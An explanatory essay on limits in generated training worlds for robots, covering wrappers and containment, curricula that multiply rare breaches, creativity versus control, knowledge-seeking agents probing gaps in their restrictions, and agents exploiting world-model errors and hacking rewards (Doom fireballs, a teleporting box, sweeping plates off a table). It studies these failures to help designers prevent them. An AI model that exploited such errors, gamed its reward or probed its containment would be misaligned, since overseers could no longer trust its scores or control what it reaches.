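The household robot connects to the generator only through a short program, often called a wrapper, which passes the robot's commands to the world and returns the next observation. Suppose the wrapper accepts only wheel speeds and gripper forces, and lowers any force above 20 newtons to 20. No command for a stronger force can then reach the world. This limit holds whether the world is a neural network or a generated program, because people wrote the wrapper and the generator can't edit it.

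The cap covers only the command. In a neural world the model also generates the effect, so it could show a glass shattering at 5 newtons or surviving a blow that would break a real one. The wrapper also has to keep the robot from using Genie 4's text input. Otherwise the robot could cause almost any event by describing it.

Some code pipelines let the generator write the agent's actions. In Agent World Model, for example, a language model writes the tools that the agent can use. To keep out a tool that deletes customer records, a designer would have to forbid it in the prompt or check the finished list of tools. OMNI-EPIC still enforces the designer's limit on actions, because its robot has the same six actions in every generated program.

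The maximum episode length is the easiest limit to keep. The wrapper stops the world after 1,000 steps, whatever is happening in it. With generated code, the designer also needs a time limit in seconds for each step, because an endless loop would prevent the step from finishing and the count from rising. The generator can still end episodes early. In OMNI-EPIC, for example, a generated function ends the episode when the robot falls.

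### What the world contains and how it behaves

Genie 4 users write content limits into the prompt, and Google DeepMind's published sample prompts contain many of them. One includes the line "Exactly two axolotls, no more". Another bans readable text from a city street. A prompt for a stained-glass landscape forbids real grass, real water and a normal sky, and rules out realism twice. In a game engine, a designer can set the number of axolotls to two, whereas a limit in a Genie 4 prompt only changes the probabilities of what the model draws.

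In a motorcycle clip that Popular AI discussed, viewers saw a bareheaded driver gain a helmet, which shows how such a limit might fail. Google's prompt gives the passenger a helmet, so the model may have copied that one, or it may have added one because most motorcyclists in its training videos wear them. This is an informal observation of a single clip, but if the viewers are right, the limit held at first and failed later, and a check of the opening image would have missed the failure.

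Nobody can inspect a whole neural world in advance, because the model generates it as the robot moves. A flat may be empty in the first frame and contain a person when the robot turns into the hallway. Genie 4's characters can also speak, so the robot might hear a voice through a wall without seeing anyone.

Google says it tested Genie 4 to prevent harmful or malicious content and that the model has strict safety guardrails. Those guardrails enforce Google's rules. A scene of a person eating breakfast doesn't break those rules, so the robot's designer would need a separate filter to exclude it.

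In environments written as code, the strength of the content limit depends on how much the language model may write. When Chen and colleagues' learner redesigned its own puzzles, it could change only 24 numbers, and no setting of those numbers adds a person, so the limit is hard. A model that writes whole scripts can build a person out of simple shapes, as OMNI-EPIC did with a metre-tall box. The limit is then soft, but a designer can still search the script for people before the robot enters the environment.

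In a world generated by a neural network, rules of behaviour such as gravity are only learned tendencies. A physics engine enforces them in code, but a script can sometimes bypass them by setting an object's position directly, which can leave a drawbridge hanging 12 metres in the air. The designer can make gravity a hard limit again by removing the functions that let scripts bypass it.

An occasional breach of a behaviour rule often matters less than a breach of the rule against people. If one in 50 dropped glasses bounces, the robot still learns to hold glasses firmly, because the other 49 break. This no longer holds if the robot learns which glasses bounce and seeks them out, which is a case of model exploitation.

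### Difficulty, reward and containment

The designer limited difficulty by starting with one room and never allowing more than ten. If the model writes the environment as code, a program can count the rooms and reject a flat with more than ten. A neural world has no list of rooms to count, and the model can keep adding new doors for as long as the session lasts. In both cases, the designer can still decide when the robot moves from one type of prompt or program to the next. But the number of rooms is only a rough guide to difficulty. One kitchen full of wet glasses may be harder than ten bare rooms, and the designer can learn this only from the robot's results.

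Errors in judging the reward can lead a robot to learn behavior the designer meant to discourage. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for each shelved plate and deducts 3 for a broken glass. By hurrying, the robot shelves two extra plates per episode but breaks one glass, so it loses a point overall. If the reward model detects only half of the breakages, perhaps because some glasses fall outside the camera's view, the average deduction drops to 1.5 and hurrying gains the robot half a point. An engine would record every breakage, but in a code-written environment a language model usually writes the scoring code, which can also be wrong, as OMNI-EPIC's success tests sometimes were.

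Containment is the only limit that is easier to keep in a neural world than in a coded one. The wrapper receives pictures and sound, which can't open files on the training computer. But Google offers Genie 4 through an online interface, so the wrapper needs a network connection even though the robot doesn't. Google can also change the model, so a designer's earlier tests may not apply to the current version.

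Containment of generated code is about as reliable as the container software, provided the container has no access to the network or the training files. If the code runs in the same process as the training program, it could rewrite the wrapper, and even the limits on actions and episode length would no longer be guaranteed.

| Limit | Hand-built simulator | Neural world | Code-written environment |
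|---|---|---|---|
| What the world may contain | hard | soft | hard if the model only sets listed parameters; otherwise soft, but people can inspect the code |
| How the world behaves | hard | soft | hard where scripts can't bypass the engine |
| Which actions exist | hard | hard for commands, soft for their effects | hard if people define the actions; soft if the generator writes them |
| What earns reward | a rule that people wrote | a model's judgement of the frames | a generated test, sometimes with a model's judgement |
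| How hard it gets | hard for anything the program counts | hard for the schedule, soft for each world | hard for the schedule and for counted objects, soft for actual difficulty |
| How long an episode lasts | hard | hard | hard, with a time limit on each step |
| What the program can reach | depends on its permissions | hard, if the wrapper handles only pictures, sound and commands | depends on where the code runs |

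### How a curriculum can multiply a rare breach

A soft limit can look adequate when the designer tests the generator but fail during training, because the curriculum changes which worlds the robot sees. In an invented example, the prompt "a house with nobody in it" produces a person in one house out of 1,000, so a batch of 10,000 houses contains about ten with a person.

Suppose also that the robot succeeds in 90% of its attempts in empty flats and in 76% when a person gets in the way. Learnability, p(1 − p), is then 0.09 for an empty flat and 0.18 for a flat with a person. A curriculum that selects flats in proportion to learnability is about twice as likely to select any given flat with a person as any given empty one, which doubles the odds of training with a person to 2 to 999.

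Each new batch might consist of variants of the flats selected from the last one, much as POET creates new courses from old ones. If the variants of a flat with a person also contain a person, the odds double again in every round. After n rounds,

share of flats with a person = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 999)

| Rounds of selection | Flats with a person, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 79 |
| 5 | 310 |
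| 8 | 2,040 |
| 10 | 5,062 |
| 12 | 8,039 |

After ten rounds, about half of the flats contain a person, because the curriculum has selected flats where the robot has more to learn. The generator's weights haven't changed, and no part of the system checks for people.

The result depends partly on flats with people in them remaining more useful for learning than empty ones. Once the robot succeeds in 90% of both kinds of flat, the odds stop rising but don't fall. If success instead reaches 99% in empty flats and stays at 76% around people, the advantage grows, and the odds rise about eighteenfold per round.

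Second, variants of a flat with a person in it have to keep the person. If half of them lose the person, the loss roughly cancels the doubling while flats with a person are rare. If every batch starts from the original prompt, the odds double only once, and each selection of 10,000 flats contains about 20 with a person. A filter that removed more than half of the flats with a person in every round would also stop the growth.

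Third, the first batch has to be large enough to contain a person. A batch of 100 flats would have no person about nine times out of ten, and the curriculum would have nothing to multiply. A better prompt also makes a first batch without a person more likely. At one breach per million flats, 99 out of 100 batches of 10,000 flats would contain no person. But if one flat in such a batch did contain a person, 13 or 14 doublings would bring the share of flats with a person to about half. So the breach rate a designer measures before training doesn't limit the rate during training, unless something checks the worlds after selection.

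### What a Darwin-complete space rules out

A Darwin-complete space includes every possible environment by definition, so if a designer removes the flats with people in them, the space is no longer Darwin-complete. Anyone who adopts Clune's goal therefore has to limit how the generator chooses from the space, or which worlds reach the agent.

This conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because the definition doesn't specify how likely any world is. A space can contain a world that the generator will practically never produce. If a flat with a person in it turned up once in 10⁵⁰ draws, no designer would need to worry about it, at least without a curriculum that favoured such flats.

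The greater difficulty is checking a world once the generator has produced it. If the generator can write any program, no method can determine for every program whether a person will ever appear. This follows from Rice's theorem, which covers nearly every question about what a program does when it runs. Limiting episodes to 1,000 steps helps, because a checker can run the program for that long and look for a person. But the outcome also depends on the robot's actions. With six possible actions per step, there are 6¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A checker can try only a tiny fraction of them, and a person might appear only after an unusual one.

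A designer can avoid most of this problem by giving up completeness. If programs may only place objects from an approved list in a fixed engine, a checker can read the list. A robot trained this way can't practice in every conceivable world, but one that puts dishes away probably doesn't need to. The limit would matter more to someone trying to produce general intelligence, as Clune was, because nobody knows in advance which worlds that would require.

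### Creativity and control

A year after Clune's proposal, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether designers can control a system meant to surprise them. They described a tension between creativity and control in open-ended search, which keeps looking for new and varied things instead of optimizing towards one fixed goal.

Their argument separates three levels: the ideal objective, which is what the designer wants, including safety; the explicit incentives, which are what the algorithm rewards; and the agent incentives, which are what the resulting agents come to pursue. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive usually translates the ideal objective fairly directly, for instance by rewarding a classifier for accuracy. In open-ended search, it's a guess about what might eventually lead to the desired result. The agent incentives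 can also differ from the explicit ones. For example, evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but the humans it produced use birth control.

In the invented household robot example, the ideal objective is a tidy, careful robot that has never trained around people, while the explicit incentive might be learnability. The curriculum followed that incentive exactly and still put people in half of the flats. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to an economic regulator, who sets the conditions but only indirectly influences what people make.

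Ecoffet and colleagues cite evidence from biology that people can sometimes shape the products of an open-ended process afterwards, though their attempts can also fail. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage without affecting the problem they were supposed to solve. We can't infer from these cases how a generator of household flats would respond to intervention. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and instead suggest experiments, such as splitting one run into several copies with different random seeds and measuring how far the results diverge.

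One of their open problems, selective discovery, closely resembles the rule against people. It requires finding good solutions without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. As a simple test, they propose searching for as many new robot behaviours as possible without trying one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because a search usually locates bad solutions by trying some. The rule against people is easier to satisfy when the environment is written in code, because a generated flat does no harm until the robot trains in it, and the designer can discard it before then. A neural world generates the flat during training, which removes much of this advantage.

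Four years later, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a stronger case for open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They argue that training on ever more human data won't be enough, partly because good data may run out. A system that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks would have to create knowledge, test it against evidence and choose what to learn from next.

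They define open-endedness from the viewpoint of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the T-th product after studying the first t. The system has to meet two conditions:

- Novelty: for every T > t, there is a later product T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something less predictable always lies ahead.
- Learnability: for t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying more of the products makes a later one easier to predict.

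This learnability concerns the observer and differs from the p(1 − p) score. A television that shows random static fails the first condition, because an observer who has learned the pattern of the noise has nothing more to discover. A television that jumps between unrelated channels fails the second, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

If the designer is also the observer, the novelty condition means that some later world will always be harder for them to predict, so a list of forbidden contents written on the first day of training will probably omit something. The learnability condition helps a little, since the designer can study the worlds generated so far and extend the list.

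But a system can also be open-ended within hard limits. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which kept finding strategies that surprised expert players although it could never break the rules of Go. They say the rules helped make the search for new strategies manageable, though the rules also kept AlphaGo from discovering anything outside Go. A flat without people restricts a robot far less than the rules of Go restricted AlphaGo, so their case for open-endedness gives little reason to drop this limit.

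Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful about safety than Ecoffet and colleagues. They want people to guide open-ended systems towards knowledge that humans can understand and benefit from, and they expect open-ended discovery to help society manage the risks of superhuman AI. Models trained on human data could help guide these systems because they have learned what people find interesting. This may well keep most of a generator's worlds relevant to people, but it is a soft limit, since such a model can still produce exceptions.

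### Is a frozen generator bounded by its training data?

A designer might reply that real generators are far from Darwin-complete. A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it can only rearrange what it learned from its data. On this view, the training data now limits which environments can be made, as the designer did before.

The reply is correct in one case, when a frozen generator keeps receiving the same prompt and ignores the learner. The generator then draws every world independently from the same distribution. An observer who has studied the first t worlds has the same expected error on every later world, so the novelty condition fails. Such a generator is not open-ended, even if its worlds look varied.

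That proof no longer applies once the learner's results affect the prompts, because the distribution of worlds then changes from round to round while the weights stay the same, as in the example with the flats. Hughes and colleagues describe a roughly similar system, AdA, which trained an agent on a curriculum drawn from a fixed set of 25 billion variants of 3D tasks. The agent's new abilities continued to surprise observers, and levelled off only after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this levelling off to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network, but the example doesn't separate the two causes.

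Even where the training data does limit what a model generates, that limit may be far from the one the designer wants. General video contains many people, so training on it doesn't help enforce the rule against people. Generators also combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways. Google DeepMind's examples include a river of pink satin winding through a meadow, which is unlikely to have appeared in the training videos.

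The size of the output space gives no useful bound either. The first Genie's tokens allow a finite number of different frames, but that number has about 2,770 digits. A language model that writes code is even less constrained by its data, because a short program can calculate results that no one has ever seen.

The reply works better for a generator with narrow training data. A version of Genie trained only on videos of robot arms is unlikely to draw a crowded railway station. A designer could also remove every video with a person in it before training, though some would probably slip through. If a million clips showed people and the filter missed one in 1,000, the model would still learn from 1,000 of them. Filtering would make people much rarer, but the designer would have to train a new model for each new rule. The limit also holds only while the model stays frozen, and several robotics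 groups update their world models with new recordings as the policy improves.

### An agent that seeks knowledge

The designer's limits might have to work without any reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its whole world as well as possible. A designer can't influence such an agent with rewards for particular tasks, so restricting its environment would be one of the few ways left to control it.

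The agent starts with many hypotheses about its world and assigns each a probability. In the original version, it prefers observations that it considers improbable, because these eliminate the most hypotheses. This works in a deterministic world but fails in a random one, where the agent would watch a television showing static forever because static is always hard to predict.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, corrected this by rewarding only information about which hypothesis is true. The information gain is the sum of w′ log₂(w′/w) over all hypotheses, where w is the probability of a hypothesis before an observation and w′ is its probability afterwards. Suppose the agent thinks a closed cupboard is equally likely to be empty or to contain a mug. Opening it gains 1 bit, while watching another second of static gains nothing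 because none of the probabilities change.

*AIXIjs* (2017) describes a software demonstration of such agents, including a test of this difference. The designer placed a source of random noise next to the agents' starting position on a grid. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and stayed with the noise, while the agent that sought information ignored it. A designer could therefore confine the first kind of agent with a distraction, but only until someone corrected the flaw in the agent's design. Neural worlds contain plenty of randomness, which might distract an agent with a simple curiosity reward in the same way.

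If an agent seeks information gain, a restricted world becomes less interesting as the agent learns about it, and any possible gap in the restriction becomes relatively more attractive. Suppose a knowledge-seeking robot has explored every room of a simulated flat and thinks there is a 1% chance that something lies behind the locked front door. Studying the kitchen further would gain it nothing, but opening the door has an expected gain of about 0.08 bits. The door is now the most valuable thing in the flat to the robot, even though it expects to find nothing there.

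A hard limit would still work. If the flat has no door and no action could reveal anything beyond the walls, the robot can't test its suspicion. A soft limit is more vulnerable, because a rare event, such as a person appearing in one flat out of 1,000, could teach the robot something new. Limiting only what the robot does may not keep it ignorant either. Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. To keep knowledge from such an agent, a designer would have to remove every source of that knowledge from the world.

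The knowledge-seeking agent has an advantage over one that maximizes reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own observations. A reward-maximizing agent would use the box to show itself the maximum reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, it would do so at the latest when its estimate of the probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. The knowledge-seeking agent wouldn't keep using the box, because it can learn nothing from observations it wrote. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge by manipulating its environment.

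These results concern idealized agents that consider every computable world and that no computer could run exactly. They indicate what a perfect seeker of information would do, but today's trained agents may behave quite differently.

Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it could learn nothing more. A designer might therefore deter the robot from using the front door by putting a permanently blank room behind it, provided the robot believed the room was there. Training environments reset, however, so a robot that remembers earlier episodes would lose at most the rest of the current 1,000 steps before returning to the flat.

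## Can the learner profit from errors in the generated world?

Training in a generated world rewards any behaviour that works there, even if it works only because of the generator's mistakes. If glasses bounce in one corner of a simulated kitchen, a household robot can save time by dropping them there. This is called model exploitation. It happens when training favours a policy because of an error in the world model, and that policy would rank lower in the real environment.

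### The agent that put out fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case, in which an agent was trained entirely inside its own world model. The model imitated a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

The world model learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters then practised against these predictions.

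In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that sometimes kept the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a particular way. No movement has this effect in the actual game.

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the model was only approximate, and was wrong most often in situations unlike its recordings. The controller could also read the prediction network's internal state, which they compare to seeing the memory of a game engine. This access made it easier to find movements that led the network to predict harmless outcomes. An agent that sees only frames, like SIMA 2, doesn't have this access, but it might still exploit the drift in Genie's worlds. For example, a robot could turn away from a dirty table until the model redrew the table as clean.

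Ha and Schmidhuber made the generated world's errors harder to exploit by adding randomness. Their network predicts a range of possible next frames and draws one. A setting called the temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely frame. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each one in the actual game.

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the actual game |
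|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent got a nearly perfect score in the model but scored slightly below random play's 210 in the real game. The model almost always drew the most likely continuation, in which no monster fires, so the agent had nothing to dodge. Higher temperatures made the monsters fire again and made the fireballs' paths less predictable. Under these conditions, a trick that depends on the model's exact response works only some of the time, but dodging remains useful. At a temperature of 1.30, the model's version of the game was too hard, and the agent learned less from it.

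The best agent exceeded the 750 steps required to solve the game. But Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing in the actual game. If they had relied on scores from the world model alone, they would have chosen 0.10.

### Two worlds that disagree about which policy is better

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general definition. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π in a world with transition rule T. Two transition rules, T and T′, are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order:

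J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Here T could be reality and T′ the world model. In a hypothetical case, a robot has to lift a box. A proper grasp succeeds 60% of the time in both worlds. Raising the hand without touching the box succeeds 90% of the time in the model and never in reality, so it ranks above the proper grasp in the model but below it in reality.

A policy can also mix the two. Training in the model favours any change that raises the success rate there, so it gradually shifts the mixture towards the empty motion.

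| Share of attempts that use the empty motion | Success in the model | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 67.5% | 45% |
| 50% | 75% | 30% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% |

Someone who watched only the scores from the model would see steady progress.

The definition depends on how the model ranks the policies, not on how accurately it predicts their success rates. If the model gave the proper grasp an 80% success rate and the empty motion 20%, it would be wrong about both, but training in it would still lead to the proper grasp. A model can also predict almost every frame correctly and still rank two policies in the wrong order.

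### Why exploitation is hard to rule out

The paper's main theorem applies to large sets of policies. If some policies do better than others in each of two worlds, and the two worlds don't rank all the policies identically, then they rank at least one pair in opposite order. So a world model that distinguishes some policies but fails to distinguish others must also reverse at least one pair.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a set of policies that contains an "open subset", meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best. The designer therefore can't avoid the problem by considering only good policies.

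The proof compares how expected return varies with the policy in each world. At any policy, each world has a direction of change that increases expected return fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises expected return in one world and lowers it in the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. The researchers prove that if the directions agree throughout an open region, the two worlds must rank every policy identically.

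The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but the difference in return may be tiny, and the pair may never come up in training. The researchers doubt that small, rare reversals matter much for safety. The theorem may not apply to a robot with a camera, because a neural network with a million weights can represent only a small part of the possible policies for a world with billions of possible images, and that part may contain no open subset. But a limited set of policies doesn't prevent exploitation, since a controller with 1,088 parameters was enough to exploit the model of Doom.

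### How it differs from reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same form in 2022, but with two reward functions instead of two transition rules. In the box example, the reward function correctly gives the robot a point for a lifted box. The error is in the physics, so a designer who checked only the reward function would miss it.

Errors in a world model also differ mathematically from errors in a reward function. A policy's expected return changes in proportion to the rewards, but it depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way. Apart from degenerate cases, if the robot has only a finite list of policies to choose from, there is an imperfect reward function that never reverses the true ranking of any two policies. The researchers show that this guarantee doesn't carry over to world models.

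The counterexample gives no reason to think that short lists of policies are dangerous. It is a task with three policies whose ranking is the same under every possible transition rule, so the guarantee fails only because the ranking cannot differ between world models. With a short list, the designer could also test every policy in reality.

### The safe horizon

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines ε-exploitability, which requires the difference in return to exceed ε in both worlds. In the box example, the proper grasp is better by 0.6 in reality and the empty motion is better by 0.3 in the model, so the two worlds are ε-exploitable for any ε below 0.3.

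Large reversals are impossible if the agent doesn't look too far ahead. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still matter, where γ is the discount factor. Let δ be the model's largest error, meaning the greatest difference between the real and predicted probability of any outcome, after any action in any state. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal can exceed ε as long as the effective horizon is at most

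H(ε, δ) = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The researchers call this the safe horizon. If ε is 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. If the largest error is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps, and a horizon of 101 steps requires an error of no more than 0.01%. The allowed error shrinks this quickly partly because ε stays at 1 while the maximum return grows. If the designer tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the maximum return, a horizon of 101 steps allows an error of about 0.11%.

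The guarantee is hard to use with a neural world, because δ depends on the single worst prediction. If in one state the model predicts with certainty that a box will jump into the robot's hand, and this never happens in reality, δ is 1. With ε at 1, the safe horizon is two steps, however good the model is in other states.

Training can still work far beyond the safe horizon. Hafner and colleagues' Minecraft agent improved by practicing in its world model with a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. With ε at 1, the guarantee would have required the model's largest error to be no more than about one in 100,000. The model sometimes changed inventory items, so its largest error was surely greater than that.

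### A box that jumped into a robot's hand

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2026) reports a case very close to the invented box example. The task was for a G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it. A world model with 1.4 billion parameters learned from 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot. The policy then learned from scratch inside the model, without demonstrations.

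The policy exploited at least two errors in the generated world. In one rollout, it moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into the robot's grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box in with what the researchers call an "invisible force". A reward model that checks for a lifted box can't detect either error, because the final frames do show one.

The researchers used the exploits to find which data the model lacked. They ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and fine-tuned the world model on the old and new recordings together. They did this seven times and collected 4.4 hours of extra data in total. People also explored the model through a virtual reality headset to look for badly modelled situations.

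The repaired model no longer produced these effects in the paper's examples. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, only one more than a policy that imitated demonstrations. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, succeeded only once after training in the same world model, so repairing the model was not enough to produce a good policy.

This kind of repair also requires carrying out the exploit in reality. That is harmless with a box, but correcting a model in which glasses bounce would require dropping real glasses.

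For comparison, the same study includes a case of reward hacking, which a perfect model of the physics would not have prevented. A four-legged robot had to push a cube into a football goal, and the reward model gave 1 point for frames that looked like part of the task and 10 for frames with the cube in the goal. With short episodes, PPO learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting 1-point rewards.

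### Recordings that include failures

Amigo and colleagues corrected their model after a policy had exposed its errors. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such errors by changing the model's training data. Robot world models usually learn from demonstrations, in which a person controls the robot and the task mostly goes well. A model trained on few failures tends to predict success. For example, if the gripper closes just beside a carrot, the model may show the gripper lifting it. Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success" and found it was the most common failure in models trained on human-collected data.

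A robot collected data by playing on its own. A vision-language model looked at the camera image and proposed a task, such as stacking a block, and a general-purpose robot policy attempted it. The prompts deliberately included unusual wording, which made the policy's behaviour more varied. The robot could run unattended for up to eight hours, and the data covered 30 hours of play with bowls, toys, blocks and a towel.

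The content of the recordings mattered as well as the amount. With six hours of training data each, the model trained on robot play predicted missed grasps better than the one trained on demonstrations, with errors of 0.066 and 0.080 on a measure of visual difference. For successful attempts, the errors were nearly the same, at 0.082 and 0.084.

The team also checked whether the model could be used to tell good policies from bad ones. They ran each of 18 policies 20 times on the real robot, and the results had a correlation of 0.88 with the success rates in the model. This comes close to testing the ranking that the theory is about, but the policies had learned from demonstrations rather than in the model, so they had had no opportunity to find its errors.

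Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned policies inside the model, starting with ones that had learned from at most ten demonstrations. They tested each version in 20 trials on the real robot. Across two tasks, fine-tuning raised the success rate by up to 65%. The paper describes this once as a gain over the original policy and once as a gain over fine-tuning in the model trained on demonstrations, so it's unclear which comparison the number refers to.

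Fine-tuning in the demonstration-trained model helped less. The policy began to exploit cases where the model did not detect a failure, and its real success rate fell. But the paper's appendix reports that policies that had partly learned such exploits often still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suspect that some exploits did little harm because they involved situations that never arise in reality.

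Training for too long also made policies worse in reality while their scores in the model kept rising. The researchers suggest stopping training early, based on real trials, or keeping the policy close to its starting point, as Hafner and colleagues did in Minecraft. Like Ha and Schmidhuber, they also found that some randomness in the model's predictions made the policies more robust.

### Predicting where a world model will fail

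If missing data causes these errors, researchers should be able to predict where they will occur. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) tested this in simulation, where they could compare each of the model's predictions with the correct outcome. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 control tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and Atari games.

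Hallucinations can be divided into three kinds. The model may misrepresent the scene from the start, for example by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data. It may ignore the agent's action and continue with whatever usually happens. Or it may begin the scene correctly and then generate an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong teleporting back into play after a point.

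Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals, which don't require the correct outcome:

- how much a predicted frame changes when the model decodes it into a picture and encodes it again
- how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of removing noise
- how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise.

Each signal is divided by the amount of movement in the scene, since busy scenes raise all three. On about 9,000 test sequences, each signal had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the quality of the model's predictions. The signals also identified tasks in which the model ignored actions, scoring between 0.87 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.92 and 0.94 at identifying scenes that went wrong later, but the amount of movement alone scored 0.93, so the signals added little on that test.

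Hansen and Wang tested whether data could repair the model by fine-tuning it on ten new tasks, with 50 recorded runs per task from each source. An agent then used the model to plan its actions in the simulator.

| Source of the new recordings | Average task score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| no new recordings | 0.276 |
| an agent that does nothing | 0.163 |
| random actions | 0.228 |
| actions chosen to trigger the first warning signal | 0.325 |
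| an expert policy | 0.362 |
| a person playing | 0.362 |
| all sources together | 0.390 |

Seeking out likely hallucinations led to about 90% of the score reached with expert or human data, without needing an expert. The agent did worse with added recordings of random actions than with no new recordings. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

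Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "first and foremost" a problem of data coverage. Their experiments support this fairly well, because changing only the data reduced all three kinds of hallucination. But data coverage probably isn't the whole explanation. In Ha and Schmidhuber's recordings, random play lasted only about 210 steps on average before a fireball killed the agent, so the training data must have included plenty of fireballs. The model still produced none at low temperature, because of how it sampled its predictions.

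Sparse coverage in the recordings matters more when a policy trains in the model than when someone only watches its videos. Training moves the policy towards any situation where the model overstates the reward, even if the recordings rarely show it. A low average error on recorded behaviour is therefore a poor predictor of the errors a trained policy will encounter.

Errors are also harder to correct when a robot practises in generated kitchens. Researchers can record how a real cup falls, but they can't send a physical robot into a kitchen that exists only in Genie to find out what should have happened.

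### Paying less for doubtful success

Another response is to leave the world model as it is and reduce the reward when its predictions look unreliable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate detector that gives every eight-frame clip a hallucination score, H, between 0 and 1. It learned from clips that the world model had generated for recorded actions, alongside the real outcomes. During policy training it no longer needs the real outcome. The adjusted reward is

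R̂ = (1 − αH) × R

where R is the original reward and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the detector gives the empty lifting motion a score of 0.8 and the proper grasp 0.1. With α at 0.3, the average reward for the empty motion falls from 0.9 to 0.68, and for the proper grasp from 0.6 to 0.58, so training still favours the empty motion. With α at 1, the rewards are 0.18 and 0.54, and training favours the proper grasp. The proper grasp earns the higher reward once α exceeds about 0.45, but a designer wouldn't know this without knowing which successes were false.

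The best setting also varied in the team's experiments, which compared training with and without the detector on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot tasks.

| Group of tasks | Without the detector | With it, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 60.9% | 63.7% |

The original policy averaged 48.7% before any practice in the world model, so most of the improvement came from the practice itself, and the detector added 2.8 points. On the Goal tasks, the detector slightly lowered success, although a stronger penalty (α = 1) raised it to 66.2%.

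On a real G1 robot, the team tested two tasks, putting a tissue in a box and hanging headphones on a stand, with 20 attempts per task. The original policy succeeded in 67.5% of attempts, an earlier world-model method called WoVR in 72.5%, and the new method in 80%. The new method succeeded in only three more attempts out of 40 than WoVR, which could easily be luck.

The detector did well in a small test. People labelled 50 clips, 18 of them as hallucinated. Given one clip of each kind, the detector scored the hallucinated one higher about 94% of the time. A measure of image quality alone did worse than guessing, so a sharp picture doesn't indicate that the events in it are right. But these clips came from recorded trajectories, and a policy that trains against the detector may find hallucinations the detector misses, since those earn the full reward.

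### Success tests that pass without success

In a code-written environment with a physics engine, a box won't normally jump into the robot's hand, but the generated success test can still be wrong. For example, if the test for clearing a table checks only that no plates remain on it, the robot could pass by sweeping them onto the floor. In the theory's terms, this is reward hacking, because the error is in the scoring rather than the physics.

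*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls this kind of error a silent false positive, in which the test accepts an incorrect attempt. Unlike the rejection of a correct attempt, a false positive lets the agent earn a high reward without doing the task.

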